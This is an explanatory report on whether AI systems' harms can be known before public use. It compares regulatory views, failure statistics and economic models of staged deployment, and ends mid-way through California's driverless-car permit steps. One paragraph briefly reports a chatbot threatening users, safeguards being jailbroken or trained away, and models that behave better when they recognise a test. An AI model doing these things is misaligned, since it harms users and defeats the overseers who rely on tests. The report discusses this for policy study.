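# Whether AI systems must be studied, tried out and put into public use before regulators can know which are harmful

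## The claim that AI must be used before its harms can be known

Governments can control a dangerous product before its release through bans, licences and required tests, which is called ex ante regulation. Lawsuits and recalls come after the product has hurt somebody. A new medicine needs approval before anyone may sell it, but most software needs no permission. Since OpenAI opened its chatbot ChatGPT to the public in November 2022, legislators in Europe and the United States have argued over which approach to take with artificial intelligence.

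To sort AI systems in advance, a regulator would have to know each one's risk profile, meaning the kinds of harm it can cause and how often and how severely each occurs. A number of lawyers, economists and AI companies argue that nobody knows this before release, because the knowledge comes only from research, limited trials and, eventually, public use. If they are right, rules made in advance are guesses. But the claim can mean several things, some much easier to defend than others, and some people who agree that the harms can't be known before release conclude that the systems should not be built.

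### The argument and its holders

The argument runs in four steps.

1. The harm an AI system does depends on its users and its setting as well as on the model, the trained program at its core.
2. Nobody can list those users and settings in advance.
3. Telling harmful systems from safe ones therefore takes research inside a developer's or evaluator's own facilities, then controlled deployment (real use that is limited, closely watched and easy to stop), then public operation (use by the general public, at scale).
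4. A ban or licence that comes before this learning will sort systems wrongly, stopping some that are harmless and passing some that are not.

Bronwyn Howell, who studies regulation at Victoria University of Wellington and the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank in Washington, has done much to defend the idea that nobody can list AI's harms in advance. Howell (2024), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, relies on an old distinction in economics between risk, where the possible outcomes and their odds are known, as in roulette, and uncertainty, where they are not. The EU's AI Act and the main American framework both use risk management, which suits cases where the outcomes and odds are known but cannot prevent a harm that nobody has thought of. Howell concludes that some harm is inevitable while society learns, and that law should concentrate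 on redress, for instance through insurance.

AEI's *Harm, Safety, Effective AI Risk Management, and Regulation* (2024) treats AI's harms as uncertain because developers make large language models, the programs behind chatbots, for other people to apply and modify in countless ways, and do not know why a model produces a given output. It is therefore "impossible ex ante to identify all potential harms". To manage a harm, someone has to define it, detect it and design an instrument against it, and nobody can define a harm they have not imagined. Pethokoukis and Howell discuss how medicines differ in *Regulating AI* (2024), an interview. A drug maker knows that the people exposed are those who take the drug, and has contracts along the supply chain. A language model may contain open-source parts from upstream and pass to downstream developers whom its maker has never met. As a warning, Howell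 cites the old rule that a man with a flag must walk in front of every motor car. Lawmakers had runaway horses in mind, though a car was easier to control than a horse, and pedestrians learned to watch for the flag instead of the car.

This claim depends on the word "all". Nobody can identify all the harms of a medicine in advance either, and regulators approve medicines anyway. AEI's post grants that developers can manage the harms they have already met, such as biased or inaccurate output. That leaves the narrower claim that any list of harms will miss some, and how many it will miss and how serious they will be are empirical questions. Some sceptics of regulation also think the danger is easier to locate than Howell does. Stout (2026), in *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer*, places it in particular capabilities and in who can get access to them, and suggests that providers of the most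 sensitive ones might check their customers' identity, much as banks do. Regulators could write such a rule before any harm occurred.

Dickinson (2026) makes a more ambitious version of the claim in *Law Proofing the Future*, building on the economist Friedrich Hayek. Hayek held that the knowledge an economy depends on is scattered among individuals, so no planner can collect it. Dickinson writes that to regulate driverless cars well, legislators would need to know the engineering of cameras and radar, as well as each community's traffic habits, the local roads and weather, and how much risk each person will accept. People often do not know their own preferences until they have to choose. Dickinson writes that "error becomes law" when statutes are written without such knowledge, because legislators' guesses become legal duties.

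Hayek's point concerns the best possible rule, one that balances everybody's preferences. A regulator who only wants cars with failing brakes off the road needs to know far less. Dickinson's main example of ignorance, alcohol, also counts against the argument it is meant to support. After at least a century of interest in the question, researchers still disagree about whether moderate drinking does good or harm, even though the public has used alcohol as widely as any product. This suggests that use alone does not supply the missing knowledge, and that somebody also has to measure, compare and keep records.

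The same difficulty affects the proposals of Adam Thierer, an analyst at the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government. In *Artificial Intelligence and Public Policy*, Thierer, Castillo O'Sullivan and Russell recommend "permissionless innovation", under which anyone may try a new technology by default, partly because forecasts of AI's future are so unreliable. In *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, Thierer (2025) asked Congress to block certain new AI rules for a limited time, so that officials and experts could find out which problems deserve regulation. Existing law would still cover harms during that time. Precedents include a 2004 federal act that held back regulation of commercial human spaceflight. But officials and experts can learn from such a period only if someone records what happens, and a broad moratorium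 might well block new duties to report incidents too.

Dean Ball, the main staff writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, makes a more tentative version of the argument. He told the podcast 80,000 Hours that "you can't govern the technology until you have a better sense of" the shape and economics of AI. He accepts small steps now but fears that big ones would lock society into a bad arrangement. In an earlier essay, which the Alexander Hamilton Institute summarises, Ball called it "backwards" to punish developers for bad outcomes before anyone has technical standards for a properly functioning model.

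### Three strengths of the claim

These writers defend different versions of the claim. The strongest is that some harms that matter for judging a system will show only when the general public uses it. Howell leans this way when she asks how anyone is to learn the risks "if we don't actually let it out there". So do Dickinson and Frazier (2025) in *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, who prefer the courts to new statutes because litigation brings out facts about failure that no rule written before deployment could anticipate. A lawsuit needs an injured plaintiff, so on this account the learning starts after the injury. If the strongest version is right, regulators must decide whether to license a system for public release before they can know some of the harms relevant to that decision.

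A more moderate version of the claim is that controlled deployment is enough to reveal harms. The Regulatory Review's *How Congress Can Rescue AI Innovation from a 50-State Maze* (2025) recommends regulatory sandboxes, in which firms try out a product under supervision and with some rules relaxed, and describes them as formalized trial and error. This view is compatible in principle with ex ante regulation of public operation. A regulator could require a period of controlled deployment and use the results to decide whether to allow public operation, roughly as in proposals to license AI like medicines.

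Finally, the claim may be only that use adds information, which hardly anyone denies. This is compatible with even the strictest licensing regime, provided that regulators also collect evidence about faults after release, known as post-market monitoring. Economists who model the problem distinguish lab learning, which comes from tests and the passage of time, from learning by doing, which comes only from adoption. This claim does not establish which kind of learning supplies the knowledge a regulator needs.

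The truism is easily confused with the demanding claim. Edesess (2026), in *We don’t know enough yet about AI to regulate it*, warns that it may be impossible to envision future dangers until they occur. His main example is Mythos, an Anthropic model that quickly found flaws in widely used software. He may be right that no legislature could have written a rule for Mythos in time. But Anthropic recognised this danger before any public release and shared the model with only about 50 large technology firms, so public use was not needed to reveal the danger.

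Ball's own view of the risks changed without a disaster. He opposed SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on catastrophic risks from frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time), but supported a narrower successor, SB 53, in 2025. In between, OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and its jump in mathematics, biology and hacking persuaded him that serious biological and cyber risks were closer. Testers can measure such gains in ability in a laboratory. By May 2026 he was discussing on Lawfare, a legal affairs site, a voluntary scheme for government testing of models before release.

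### The arithmetic of rare failures

Statistics offers the demanding claim better support than most of its holders do. Suppose a fault turns up in any one conversation with probability *p*, independently of the others. A single conversation passes without the fault with probability 1 − *p*, so a test of *n* conversations misses it entirely with probability

(1 − *p*)^*n*.

A tester who sees no faults in *n* conversations and wants 95% confidence that the fault rate is below *p* needs *n* to be large enough that (1 − *p*)^*n*, the probability of seeing no faults if the rate were *p*, falls to 0.05. Solving for *n* gives ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*). The numerator is about −3 and, for small *p*, the denominator is about −*p*, so the tester needs roughly 3/*p* fault-free conversations.

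A fault that occurs once in a million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing at least once in 100,000 tests, but it would occur about 100 times a day in a service with 100 million daily conversations. To bound the fault's rate at one in a million, a developer would need about three million tests without the fault, and a service right at that bound would still produce 100 faults a day. To bound it at one fault a day, the developer would need about 300 million conversations without the fault, equal to three days of the service's public traffic.

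The argument that only public use can reveal rare faults assumes that each test yields only a pass or a fail. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) instead estimates an elicitation probability for every query in a test set, which is the chance that the query produces the bad behaviour, such as help with a dangerous chemical synthesis. Most of these probabilities are tiny, but the largest ones grow in a regular way as the number of queries rises, and the researchers extend that trend to volumes they have not tested. Their forecasts held across up to three orders of magnitude, equivalent to going from 100,000 queries to 100 million. A developer can therefore predict some failures before they happen.

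According to *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026), the forecast predicts too little harm when deployment contains a rare kind of input that the test set lacks. If a model's behaviour on common inputs reveals little about its behaviour on rare ones, no forecaster who sees only common inputs can do better. Testers can feed a model the inputs most likely to make it fail, but they have to think of those inputs first, and provoking many severe failures may itself be dangerous.

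Rarity and novelty are therefore separate problems. Testing at high volume, or extrapolation, can deal with a fault that is merely rare. Howell's point that the settings of use cannot all be listed has more force against faults that depend on a kind of user or request no tester has imagined. But it shows only that testing needs unfamiliar users, not that it needs the whole public. Ten thousand varied strangers in a controlled deployment may make the same odd requests as the public would, though they may not if the people at risk are those who never join trials. The tester must also recognise the fault when it appears. This is easy when the system gives out a recipe for a poison, but hard when it gives advice that does its damage months later, and three days of public use would not reveal that kind of harm either.

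### Collingridge's dilemma

Learning from use takes time, and society may lose control of a technology meanwhile. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He wrote that early in a technology's life, "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen", a line that *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights, Is It Innovation* (2025) quotes. By the time the effects are plain, change is slow and expensive because firms have invested, people have formed habits and other systems have come to depend on the technology. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which an international group of experts wrote for policymakers, describes a similar "evidence dilemma". According to the report, evidence on harm from AI-generated media is now robust, whereas evidence on risks from future capabilities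 comes only from models, laboratory studies and theory.

The case for waiting relies on half of this dilemma. Its defenders stress how little anyone knows at the start and pass quickly over how little anyone may be able to do at the end. They reply that laws become entrenched too. Dickinson and Frazier point out that a statute creates expectations and compliance industries, and survives by inertia even when it is bad. They are surely right about some statutes. But since both technology and law can become entrenched, it makes sense to ask which would be easier to undo in a given case. Dickinson and Frazier themselves describe a legal remedy, the sunset clause, under which a rule expires unless evidence justifies renewing it. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but nobody can recall open weights, the files of a model that anyone may download, run and modify.

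Collingridge thought people could deal with the dilemma by making decisions they could correct as evidence came in. This gives controlled deployment a value apart from statistics, because people can learn about a system while someone can still switch it off. Iterative deployment, which means releasing successive systems and learning from each, is meant to offer the same advantage, but loses some of it when a release reaches the whole public.

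### One premise, opposite conclusions

In *Why we should regulate AI before development*, the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, starts from almost the same premise as Howell, that dangerous behaviour may not appear until a system is operating in the real world. Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users after release, and users got round ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its launch despite thorough testing. Others can retrain a model that passed its tests and remove its safety training for as little as $200, and a capable model may learn to recognise a test and behave better during it. Howell would agree with much of this, but the centre concludes that states should intervene before development, decide which systems are too risky to build, and demand guarantees of safety first.

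The Future of Life Institute, an American organisation that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, makes a similar argument. In *The Pause Letter*, Aguirre (2024) writes that developers do not know what abilities or risks the next generation of models will have. He defends the institute's 2023 call for a pause of at least six months on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model.

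A philosophical version of the worry goes further, holding that a language model's good behaviour in a test gives no reason to expect good behaviour elsewhere. A car that does well in a crash test will probably do well on the road, because engineers designed the frame to absorb the impact and so know why it did well. Nobody has comparable knowledge of what a language model has picked up in training. As it stands, this argument is too strong, since the forecasts of Jones and colleagues succeed without any such knowledge. It would also undermine learning from use, because a year of good behaviour in public would be just another test and would give no reason to expect good behaviour with next year's users.

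Not knowing whether an AI system is harmful, then, does not by itself favour release or prohibition. Each side needs a further premise, such as one about who bears the burden of proof. Thierer (2014), in *Problems with precautionary principle-minded tech regulation & a Federal Robotics Commission*, treats innovators as "innocent until proven guilty" unless a thorough analysis of costs and benefits shows a clear need for restraint. Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, took the opposite view in a debate with Ball, published as The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*. He argued that a company should have to satisfy independent experts that its system is safe enough, as makers of drugs and aircraft do. Ball objected that nobody can prove a negative, and that aviation regulators ask for specific facts about an aircraft's parts that have no counterpart yet for general-purpose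 AI. Tegmark answered that a firm can show that a risk is below a stated number, as builders of nuclear reactors must.

The burden of proof matters because a lack of evidence favors whichever side does not bear it, and how much evidence exists depends partly on who has looked for it. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) quotes Jacob Helberg, a policy adviser, who dismissed rules against AI discrimination because there had not been "massive evidence" of it.

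Learning by trial and error makes sense if society can survive the errors and repair the damage. Howell cites a Stanford count of 123 AI incidents in 2023, which is tiny compared with how much AI is used. A count of recorded incidents is decent evidence about frequent and visible harms, but very poor evidence about a catastrophe that has not happened yet. Tegmark accepts that learning from mistakes worked for fire and cars, and he would keep using it for most AI. But he thinks superintelligence, AI that outperforms all humans at essentially every mental task, is like hydrogen bombs, where one mistake is too many.

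Ball concedes that liability is a poor remedy for extreme risks. If a model helped someone start a pandemic that did $100 trillion of damage, he says, a court could bankrupt OpenAI and still leave most of the loss uncompensated. AEI's post also allows that officials should block a release once "waiting and learning" stops being prudent. Ball and Tegmark disagree mostly about how likely such outcomes are, and neither has much to measure in estimating that likelihood. When pressed for his probability of doom, Ball said 0.01%, and later admitted that he had made the number up on the spot.

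Advocates of prohibition must also explain how scientists could come to agree that superintelligence is safe to develop. The Future of Life Institute's statement of October 2025 calls for a ban on developing it until there is broad scientific consensus that this can be done safely, and strong public support. Ball argues that reaching such a consensus would require researchers to build at least large parts of such a system and study it in a "constrained setting". If tests can never show safety, the ban would be permanent. If they sometimes can, then the premise that the ban's supporters share with Howell is false as a general rule, and the useful work is to find out which harms tests catch and which they miss.

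### Four questions for each case

That is a matter for cases, and four questions make them comparable.

1. What did people know before use? If developers or outsiders had already identified the harm, ignorance cannot excuse the release, though other things might.
2. What did use reveal? A new kind of harm counts for more here than another instance of a familiar one, and a better estimate of how often a known fault occurs falls somewhere between.
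3. Could a more limited stage have revealed it? This separates the claim that public operation is indispensable from the claim that controlled deployment is enough. It calls for some care, because almost any failure looks easy to test for once somebody has described it.
4. Was the harm reversible? A company can correct a false answer or withdraw a hosted model. It cannot bring back someone who has died, and it cannot retrieve a file that strangers have copied.

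## Two economic models of when to wait and when to deploy

Waiting for evidence makes sense only if evidence will arrive during the wait. Two economic models from 2024 both start from this point but lead to nearly opposite advice, because they rest on different assumptions about where the evidence comes from. In one, society relies on lab learning, which needs no users, while in the other it relies on learning by doing, which speeds up as adoption widens. Both models also depend on reversibility, meaning whether people can undo a release and its harm once they know about the harm.

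### Learning that only takes time

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, describe an economy with many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one whose output grows faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster. In a disaster, every sector using the new technology suffers damage, which is larger the more powerful the technology has become, and some sectors cannot switch back to the old one. They give the example of language models in secondary schools, which may be impossible to remove even after it is clear that students learn less with them.

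In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming, and *μ* is the probability that one is. If one is coming, it arrives at a constant rate *λ*, so each year without a disaster is slight evidence that none is coming, and *μ* falls at the rate *λμ*(1 − *μ*). In their numerical example, *μ* starts at 20%, and a disaster takes 20 years on average to arrive if one is coming. By that formula, *μ* drops to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and 3% after 40. The model assumes that the number of sectors using the technology doesn't affect how fast *μ* falls. Acemoglu and Lensman make this assumption for simplicity, but they also defend it, arguing that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption.

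A planner, meaning an imaginary decision-maker who cares about everybody's welfare, should switch a sector over when the gain from switching now exceeds the expected loss from getting stuck. Let *N* and *O* be the sector's current output with the new and the old technology, growing at rates *g* and *h*. Let *D* be the damage per unit of new output after a disaster, *η* the probability that the sector cannot switch back, and *ρ* the rate at which the planner discounts the future. With the settings of their example, the rule is to switch when

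*N* − *O* > *μλη* × [ *O* / (*ρ* − *h*) + (*D* − 1)*N* / (*ρ* − *g*) ].

The left side is the extra output now. On the right, *μλ* is the rate at which the planner expects a disaster, and the bracket is the total loss to a stuck sector from then on. This loss is the output of the old technology, which the sector can no longer return to, plus the amount by which the new technology's damage exceeds its output. If every sector could switch back, *η* and the whole right side would be zero, and the planner would adopt the new technology as soon as it produced more than the old one. Uncertainty about harm therefore gives this planner a reason to wait only if sectors might also get stuck.

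Because *D* differs between sectors, the planner first allows the new technology in those with the least to lose, then in others as *μ* falls and the technology's advantage over the old one grows. Adoption is therefore gradual, and it usually speeds up only once society is fairly sure that there will be no disaster.

Surprisingly, faster growth can call for slower adoption. The discount rate in the example is 4%, and the new technology grows at either 2.6% or 3.8% a year. Damage that starts at 1 a year and grows with the technology has a present value of 1/0.014, or about 71, in the slower case and 1/0.002, or 500, in the faster one. Most of the benefit of fast growth also lies in the distant future, so a short delay loses only a small share of it. Under the model's rule, full adoption takes about 40 years at 2.6% and almost 60 at 3.8%. The first sector adopts the faster technology sooner,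 after about 9 years instead of 18, because the gap in output opens earlier. By year 30, though, the faster technology has spread to only about 14% of sectors, against 29% for the slower one.

These figures are not forecasts; ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. Acemoglu and Lensman set the chance of disaster at twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, assume that half of the sectors cannot abandon the technology, and let damage range from one to five times a sector's output. The factor of 500 arises because 3.8% is only just below the discount rate. In sectors where the damage is smaller than the technology's output, the result reverses, and faster growth calls for more adoption. The model therefore supports delay for a technology that does severe damage and is hard to abandon, but it does not establish whether AI is such a technology.

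Private firms in the model adopt the new technology too early, because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt it in the wrong order across sectors, since a use such as AI-made disinformation can be profitable for a social media platform and disastrous for democracy. A uniform tax can slow adoption but cannot change that order, whereas a rule that keeps the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until a certain date can change it. A regulator writing such a rule must know roughly in which sectors the damage could be greatest, and Acemoglu and Lensman think it reasonable to assume some such knowledge. This does not quite contradict Howell's argument that officials cannot list AI's harms in advance, because ranking sectors by potential damage takes much less knowledge than listing every possible harm.

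### Learning that needs users

Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, takes up the same question in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), but in his model knowledge of the harms comes from deployment. He doubts that a laboratory can show what AI will do to misinformation, education or jobs. Economic Policy's summary of his study, *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, explains that the argument for a pause depends on learning during it. If nobody can learn without deploying, a pause delays both the benefits and the discovery of the harms.

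His model has two periods and five symbols.

- *b* is the benefit per unit of adoption in each period.
- *d* is the damage per unit of adoption if the system is harmful. It is greater than *b*, so nobody would want a system known to be harmful.
- *μ* is the probability, before any use, that the system is harmful.
- *δ* is the discount factor, the value today of one unit of benefit in the second period.
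- *x* is the rate of adoption in the first period, from 0 to 1.

Gans assumes that if the system is harmful, the chance of detecting this in the first period equals *x*, the share of full adoption, so a tenth of full adoption gives a 10% chance. A safe system is never mistaken for a harmful one.

Suppose the first period passes quietly. Either the system is harmful and nobody noticed, which had probability *μ*(1 − *x*), or it is safe, which had probability 1 − *μ*. By Bayes' rule the new probability of harm is the first of these divided by their sum:

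*μ̃* = *μ*(1 − *x*) / [*μ*(1 − *x*) + 1 − *μ*].

If *μ* is 0.3 and adoption is one half, a quiet period lowers the probability to 0.15/0.85, or about 0.18. With full adoption, a quiet period lowers it to zero.

Gans compares first-period adoption with what the planner would choose if no learning were possible. He calls a planner optimistic if adoption looks worthwhile on present beliefs (*b* exceeds *μd*) and pessimistic if it does not.

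| | Adoption can be reversed | Adoption cannot be reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Learning by doing | Accelerate | Delay if optimistic, accelerate if pessimistic |
| Lab learning | No change | Delay if optimistic, no change if pessimistic |

When society learns by doing and can reverse adoption, early adoption also produces useful information, so the planner wants more of it. Lab results arrive whatever the level of adoption, so they give no reason to adopt early, and a pessimist waits for them. When adoption is permanent, an optimist holds back to limit the number of people who are stuck with the technology. *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* (Gans 2025), in the version published in *Economic Policy*, likewise concludes that learning by doing generally favours acceleration, and more strongly when society can reverse course.

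### An illustration in numbers

The values *b* = 1, *d* = 4, *δ* = 0.9 and *μ* = 0.3 are illustrative and do not describe any real system. Without learning, full adoption is worth 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.2 in each period, so a planner who could never learn would not adopt the technology at all.

With reversible learning by doing, the planner can adopt the system in full, lose 0.2 on average in the first period, and withdraw it if it proves harmful. With probability 0.7 it proves safe and yields 1 in the second period, so the expected second-period gain is worth 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 today. The total is −0.2 + 0.63 = 0.43. A planner who expects the system to do net harm should therefore still release it to everybody, because the release shows whether it is harmful.

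In general, this gamble pays when *b* − *μd* + *δ*(1 − *μ*)*b* is positive, which means when

*μ* < (1 + *δ*)*b* / (*d* + *δb*).

The right side is about 0.39 in the illustration. Gans's January 2024 draft has *d* − *δb* in the denominator, which would raise the limit to 0.61, but the payoffs in the same proof give *d* + *δb*. At *μ* = 0.5, a release would fall within the misprinted limit but lose 0.55.

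Suppose instead that nobody who adopts in the first period can stop. Full adoption then loses 0.2 now and a discounted 0.18 later, whatever anyone learns. Partial adoption also loses. Below a rate of about 0.22, the planner would not expand even after a quiet period, so the trial only adds losses. Above that rate, the value of adopting at rate *x* has three parts: −0.2*x* in the first period, 0.9 × (−0.2 + 0.9*x*) from expanding after a quiet one, and −0.81*x*² from users stuck with a system that proved harmful. The sum peaks at about −0.065 near *x* = 0.38, so the best first-period adoption rate is zero.

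The draft's formula gives a recommended rate of about 0.33 here, but the draft's payoffs do not support that rate. With these values of *b*, *d* and *δ*, the table's entry "accelerate if pessimistic" is true only if *μ* is between 0.25 and about 0.286. If *μ* is higher, a pessimist who cannot reverse the decision should stay out.

The planner now also has a laboratory test that takes one period and catches 80% of harmful systems. Safe systems contribute 0.7. The test misses a fifth of the harmful ones, which are 6% of all systems, and each does net damage of 3, which subtracts 0.18. The result is 0.52, or 0.468 after discounting. Waiting for the test is therefore better than releasing the system to everyone, even though only public release exposes every harmful system. The two options break even when the test catches about 75%. Adding more periods does not change this figure as long as adoption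 is reversible, because from the third period on both routes have exposed every harmful system. If adoption is irreversible, the alternative to waiting is worth nothing, so any test that catches more than about 22% is worth waiting for.

The dispute between the two models is therefore partly about measurement. Gans accepts that a more precise lab test would be valuable. He expects test results to carry over well where the process under study stays stable, as with drugs and building codes, and badly where people change their behaviour in response to the system. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, Gans (2026) adds that an AI model may answer one prompt very well and a nearly identical one wrongly, while its users see only coarse signals of its overall quality. A high average score in the lab may therefore be a poor predictor of how the model performs on one user's task.

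### What has to happen after the bad news

The 0.43 holds only if a harmful system does visible harm within the first period, somebody traces the harm to the system, and a regulator withdraws it. Gans assumes that all of this happens. Let *r* be the chance that it does after full adoption. If it never happens, full adoption loses 0.38 over the two periods. Withdrawing a harmful system saves 3 in the second period, which adds 0.3 × 3 × 0.9 = 0.81 if the regulator withdraws every harmful system. Full adoption is thus worth −0.38 + 0.81*r*, which is a loss if *r* is below about 0.47.

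This standard is harder to meet than it may sound. If visibility, attribution and withdrawal each have an independent 80% chance, *r* is 0.51 and the gain shrinks from 0.43 to about 0.03. At 75% each, full adoption produces a loss. Even at 80% each, a lab test that catches only 27% of harmful systems would be better than public release, provided that the regulator acts on its results. Acting on a test is probably easier than withdrawing a product, since nobody depends on the product before its release.

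A lack of bad news may also be weaker evidence of safety than Gans supposes. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) study a regulator who does not know how, or how fast, a developer will learn about harm. They identify the pattern of learning that would hurt society most under a badly designed rule, such as a steady tax on research. In that pattern, nobody learns anything for a while, and then bad news becomes possible. Each stretch without bad news makes the developer just hopeful enough to continue, although a regulator with the same belief would stop. Koh and Sanguanmoo consider this pattern natural for harms that are lumpy and extreme, such as a pandemic or a market crash. They propose a hard limit on development, which the regulator moves only when its own beliefs change.

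Gans also treats adoption as either fully reversible or fully permanent, which leaves out most real products. Acemoglu and Lensman's *η* can cover the cases in between. If half of the first-period users cannot switch back after harm appears, the best first-period adoption in the illustration is about 0.75, and adopting at that level is worth about 0.05. The planner should adopt in full if fewer than about 38% are stuck, and should not adopt at all if more than about 64% are. The published files of an open-weight model belong near the permanent end. A school that has rebuilt its courses around a chatbot may be unable to switch back, even if the chatbot runs on a company's own servers and so looks fully reversible.

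Withdrawal also does not undo earlier damage. Even in Gans's reversible case, the first-period damage stays in the sum, which is acceptable when the damage is money and the planner can set it against later gains. The conclusion also depends on the size of the damage. Raising *d* from 4 to 5.5 makes full adoption a losing choice even with perfect detection and a regulator who always acts. Nobody has good estimates of *d* or *μ* for a new AI system, so the model is more useful for finding which assumptions a recommendation depends on than for making one.

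### How much a small trial can reveal

Gans's most consequential assumption is that the chance of detecting harm rises in proportion to adoption. This makes a trial on a few per cent of the population nearly useless, since it has only a few per cent chance of exposing a harmful system. Yet *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (Gans 2024), an essay for a general audience, recommends small-scale experiments to find harms early enough to limit the damage. That advice is sensible, but in the two-period illustration an experiment with a tenth of full adoption could not change the planner's decision.

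In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) assume that a small group of users can supply the signal. In the first period, the developer runs a beta test, a controlled deployment to a limited number of users, and the results guide the decision about everyone else. If *m* people take part and *K* people are needed to guarantee an answer, the chance of getting one is (*m*/*K*)^*α*. Because *α* is below 1, each additional user adds less to that chance than the one before. If *α* is one half and guaranteeing an answer requires the entire population, a trial on 1% of the population has a 10% chance of giving an answer, compared with 1% in Gans's model. As *α* approaches zero, a trial on even a handful of users becomes almost certain to give an answer.

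Suppose, in the same illustration, that a trial on 1% of the population settles the question. The trial loses 0.002 in the first period and gains the full 0.63 in the second, for a total of 0.628, compared with 0.43 for full release and 0.468 for the laboratory test. Even if trial users can never stop, the trial is still worth about 0.62, whereas irreversible adoption was worth nothing when detection depended on scale. Guerreiro and colleagues miss this case. They represent irreversibility by giving the second period no weight, which also removes the reason to learn. They conclude that a regulator should then simply permit or forbid a release based on its expected value.

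They quote Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who believes that "the only way to appropriately address" AI's risks is "to ship product and learn". Their model supports learning, but not the assumption that learning requires shipping to everybody. When they first presented the paper, many people found it implausible that a firm would hold back a product to learn about risks to society. They now cite Anthropic's restricted release of its Mythos model in April 2026 as an example of a firm doing this.

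Whether a small trial can replace a public release depends on the kind of harm. A trial with a few thousand users may well reveal that a chatbot gives dangerous instructions, but it cannot show what happens to exams when every student has the chatbot, or to wages when every employer does, because those effects appear only at scale. Gans's assumption fits such harms best. But they also tend to build up slowly and have many possible causes, and schools and firms may be unable to go back by the time anyone has measured them. So where public use is most needed to detect harm, *r* is likely to be low and *η* high, and learning by doing is least valuable.

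### Who decides when to expand

A planner who weighs everyone's interests would choose the right trial. A developer might not, because it bears only part of the harm to others and, Guerreiro and colleagues assume, tends to be more optimistic than the public about the risks. Economists' usual remedy is a tax equal to the harm. If the government collects the tax after the harm occurs, an optimistic developer expects to pay little and releases too much. To collect it in advance, officials would need to know what the developer believes, and developers could lower their tax by pretending to be pessimistic. Limits on a company's liability make a tax collected after the harm even less of a deterrent.

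Guerreiro and colleagues propose a two-stage rule instead. If the regulator is fairly confident that the harm is small, it permits immediate release. Otherwise it caps the number of trial users and decides after seeing the results whether the developer may expand or must withdraw. In their model, this rule achieves the best possible outcome even if the regulator does not know the developer's beliefs. That result follows partly from their assumptions, since they measure welfare by the regulator's beliefs and assume that no developer is more pessimistic than the regulator. If a more optimistic developer is right, the trial delays a good product. Guerreiro and colleagues also grant that liability after the fact works well where developers know much more than regulators, both largely agree about the risks, and courts can enforce payment.

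*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026), a later paper, replaces the two stages with a moving limit. Its model combines learning by doing with lab learning, also called learning by waiting. Adoption cannot be reversed, and the regulator caps how far a technology may spread in each period, revising the cap as evidence comes in from use or with time. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that this cap gives the best worst-case guarantee, whatever the firm privately learns. The cap follows the path the regulator would choose itself, so no rule can do better if the firm knows nothing that the regulator does not. If the firm knows more and chooses to go slower, that only improves the outcome.

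In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, a side effect may become visible only when a technology has spread widely and enough time has passed, so a firm cannot get all the evidence early by adding users. They also ask whether a regulator would still want to apply its rule later. Once a technology has spread, for instance, the regulator may no longer gain by carrying out the policy it announced. Among the rules that give the same guarantee, the adjustable speed limit is the only one that the regulator never has reason to abandon. This answers part of the worry about officials who fail to act, but only for a regulator who pursues the public interest, not for one who gives in to lobbying.

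Limited release can have a purpose besides learning. *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) models a bank and an attacker who both search the bank's software for unknown flaws. Giving the bank early access to a capable model lets it repair flaws before the attacker can use the same model. The danger is already known in this case, and the delay is used to reduce it. The best policy may be to withhold the model, stage its release or release it at once, depending on how much is lost by delaying wider access.

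All these proposals depend on evidence from one stage applying to the next. In Gans's two-period model the system stays the same, but AI companies often replace a model within a year. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a study of how firms should adopt AI, finds that an active and expensive pilot can still have little value if its lessons apply only to one model or a temporary interface. The study is about profit, but the same problem affects evidence of harm. If a chatbot causes little harm in a year, a regulator should lower its estimate of *μ* for that chatbot. The regulator should lower the estimate less for a successor that can browse the web and spend its users' money if those new abilities bring new ways to do harm.

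## Driverless cars: permits, test miles and public roads

California law requires separate permits for the research, controlled deployment and public operation of driverless cars. Companies must also count their miles and report their crashes, so it is possible to check what each stage revealed.

### California's permits

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has allowed testing with a person at the wheel since September 2014. A second set of rules, described in PropertyCasualty360's *California DMV approves driverless testing and public use rules for autonomous vehicles* (2018), allowed driverless testing and public use from April 2018. The DMV rewrote both sets in April 2026. The new rules are in its *Order to Adopt Article 3.7 Regulations*, which covers testing, and its *Order to Adopt Article 3.8 Regulations*, which covers public service. They require a company with ordinary-sized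 cars to go through four steps.

1. It tests the cars under controlled conditions that imitate, as closely as practicable, the roads and weather it has in mind. The company itself judges whether the results justify going further.
2. It applies to test on public roads with a trained safety driver. It must show that it can pay $5 million in damages, and describe its safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk. It may carry members of the public but may not charge them.
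3. After 50,000 miles with a safety driver, it may apply to test with nobody at the wheel. The application lists the past year's collisions, hard braking and failures of the driving system. The company must keep a communication link to every car and answer emergency services within 30 seconds.
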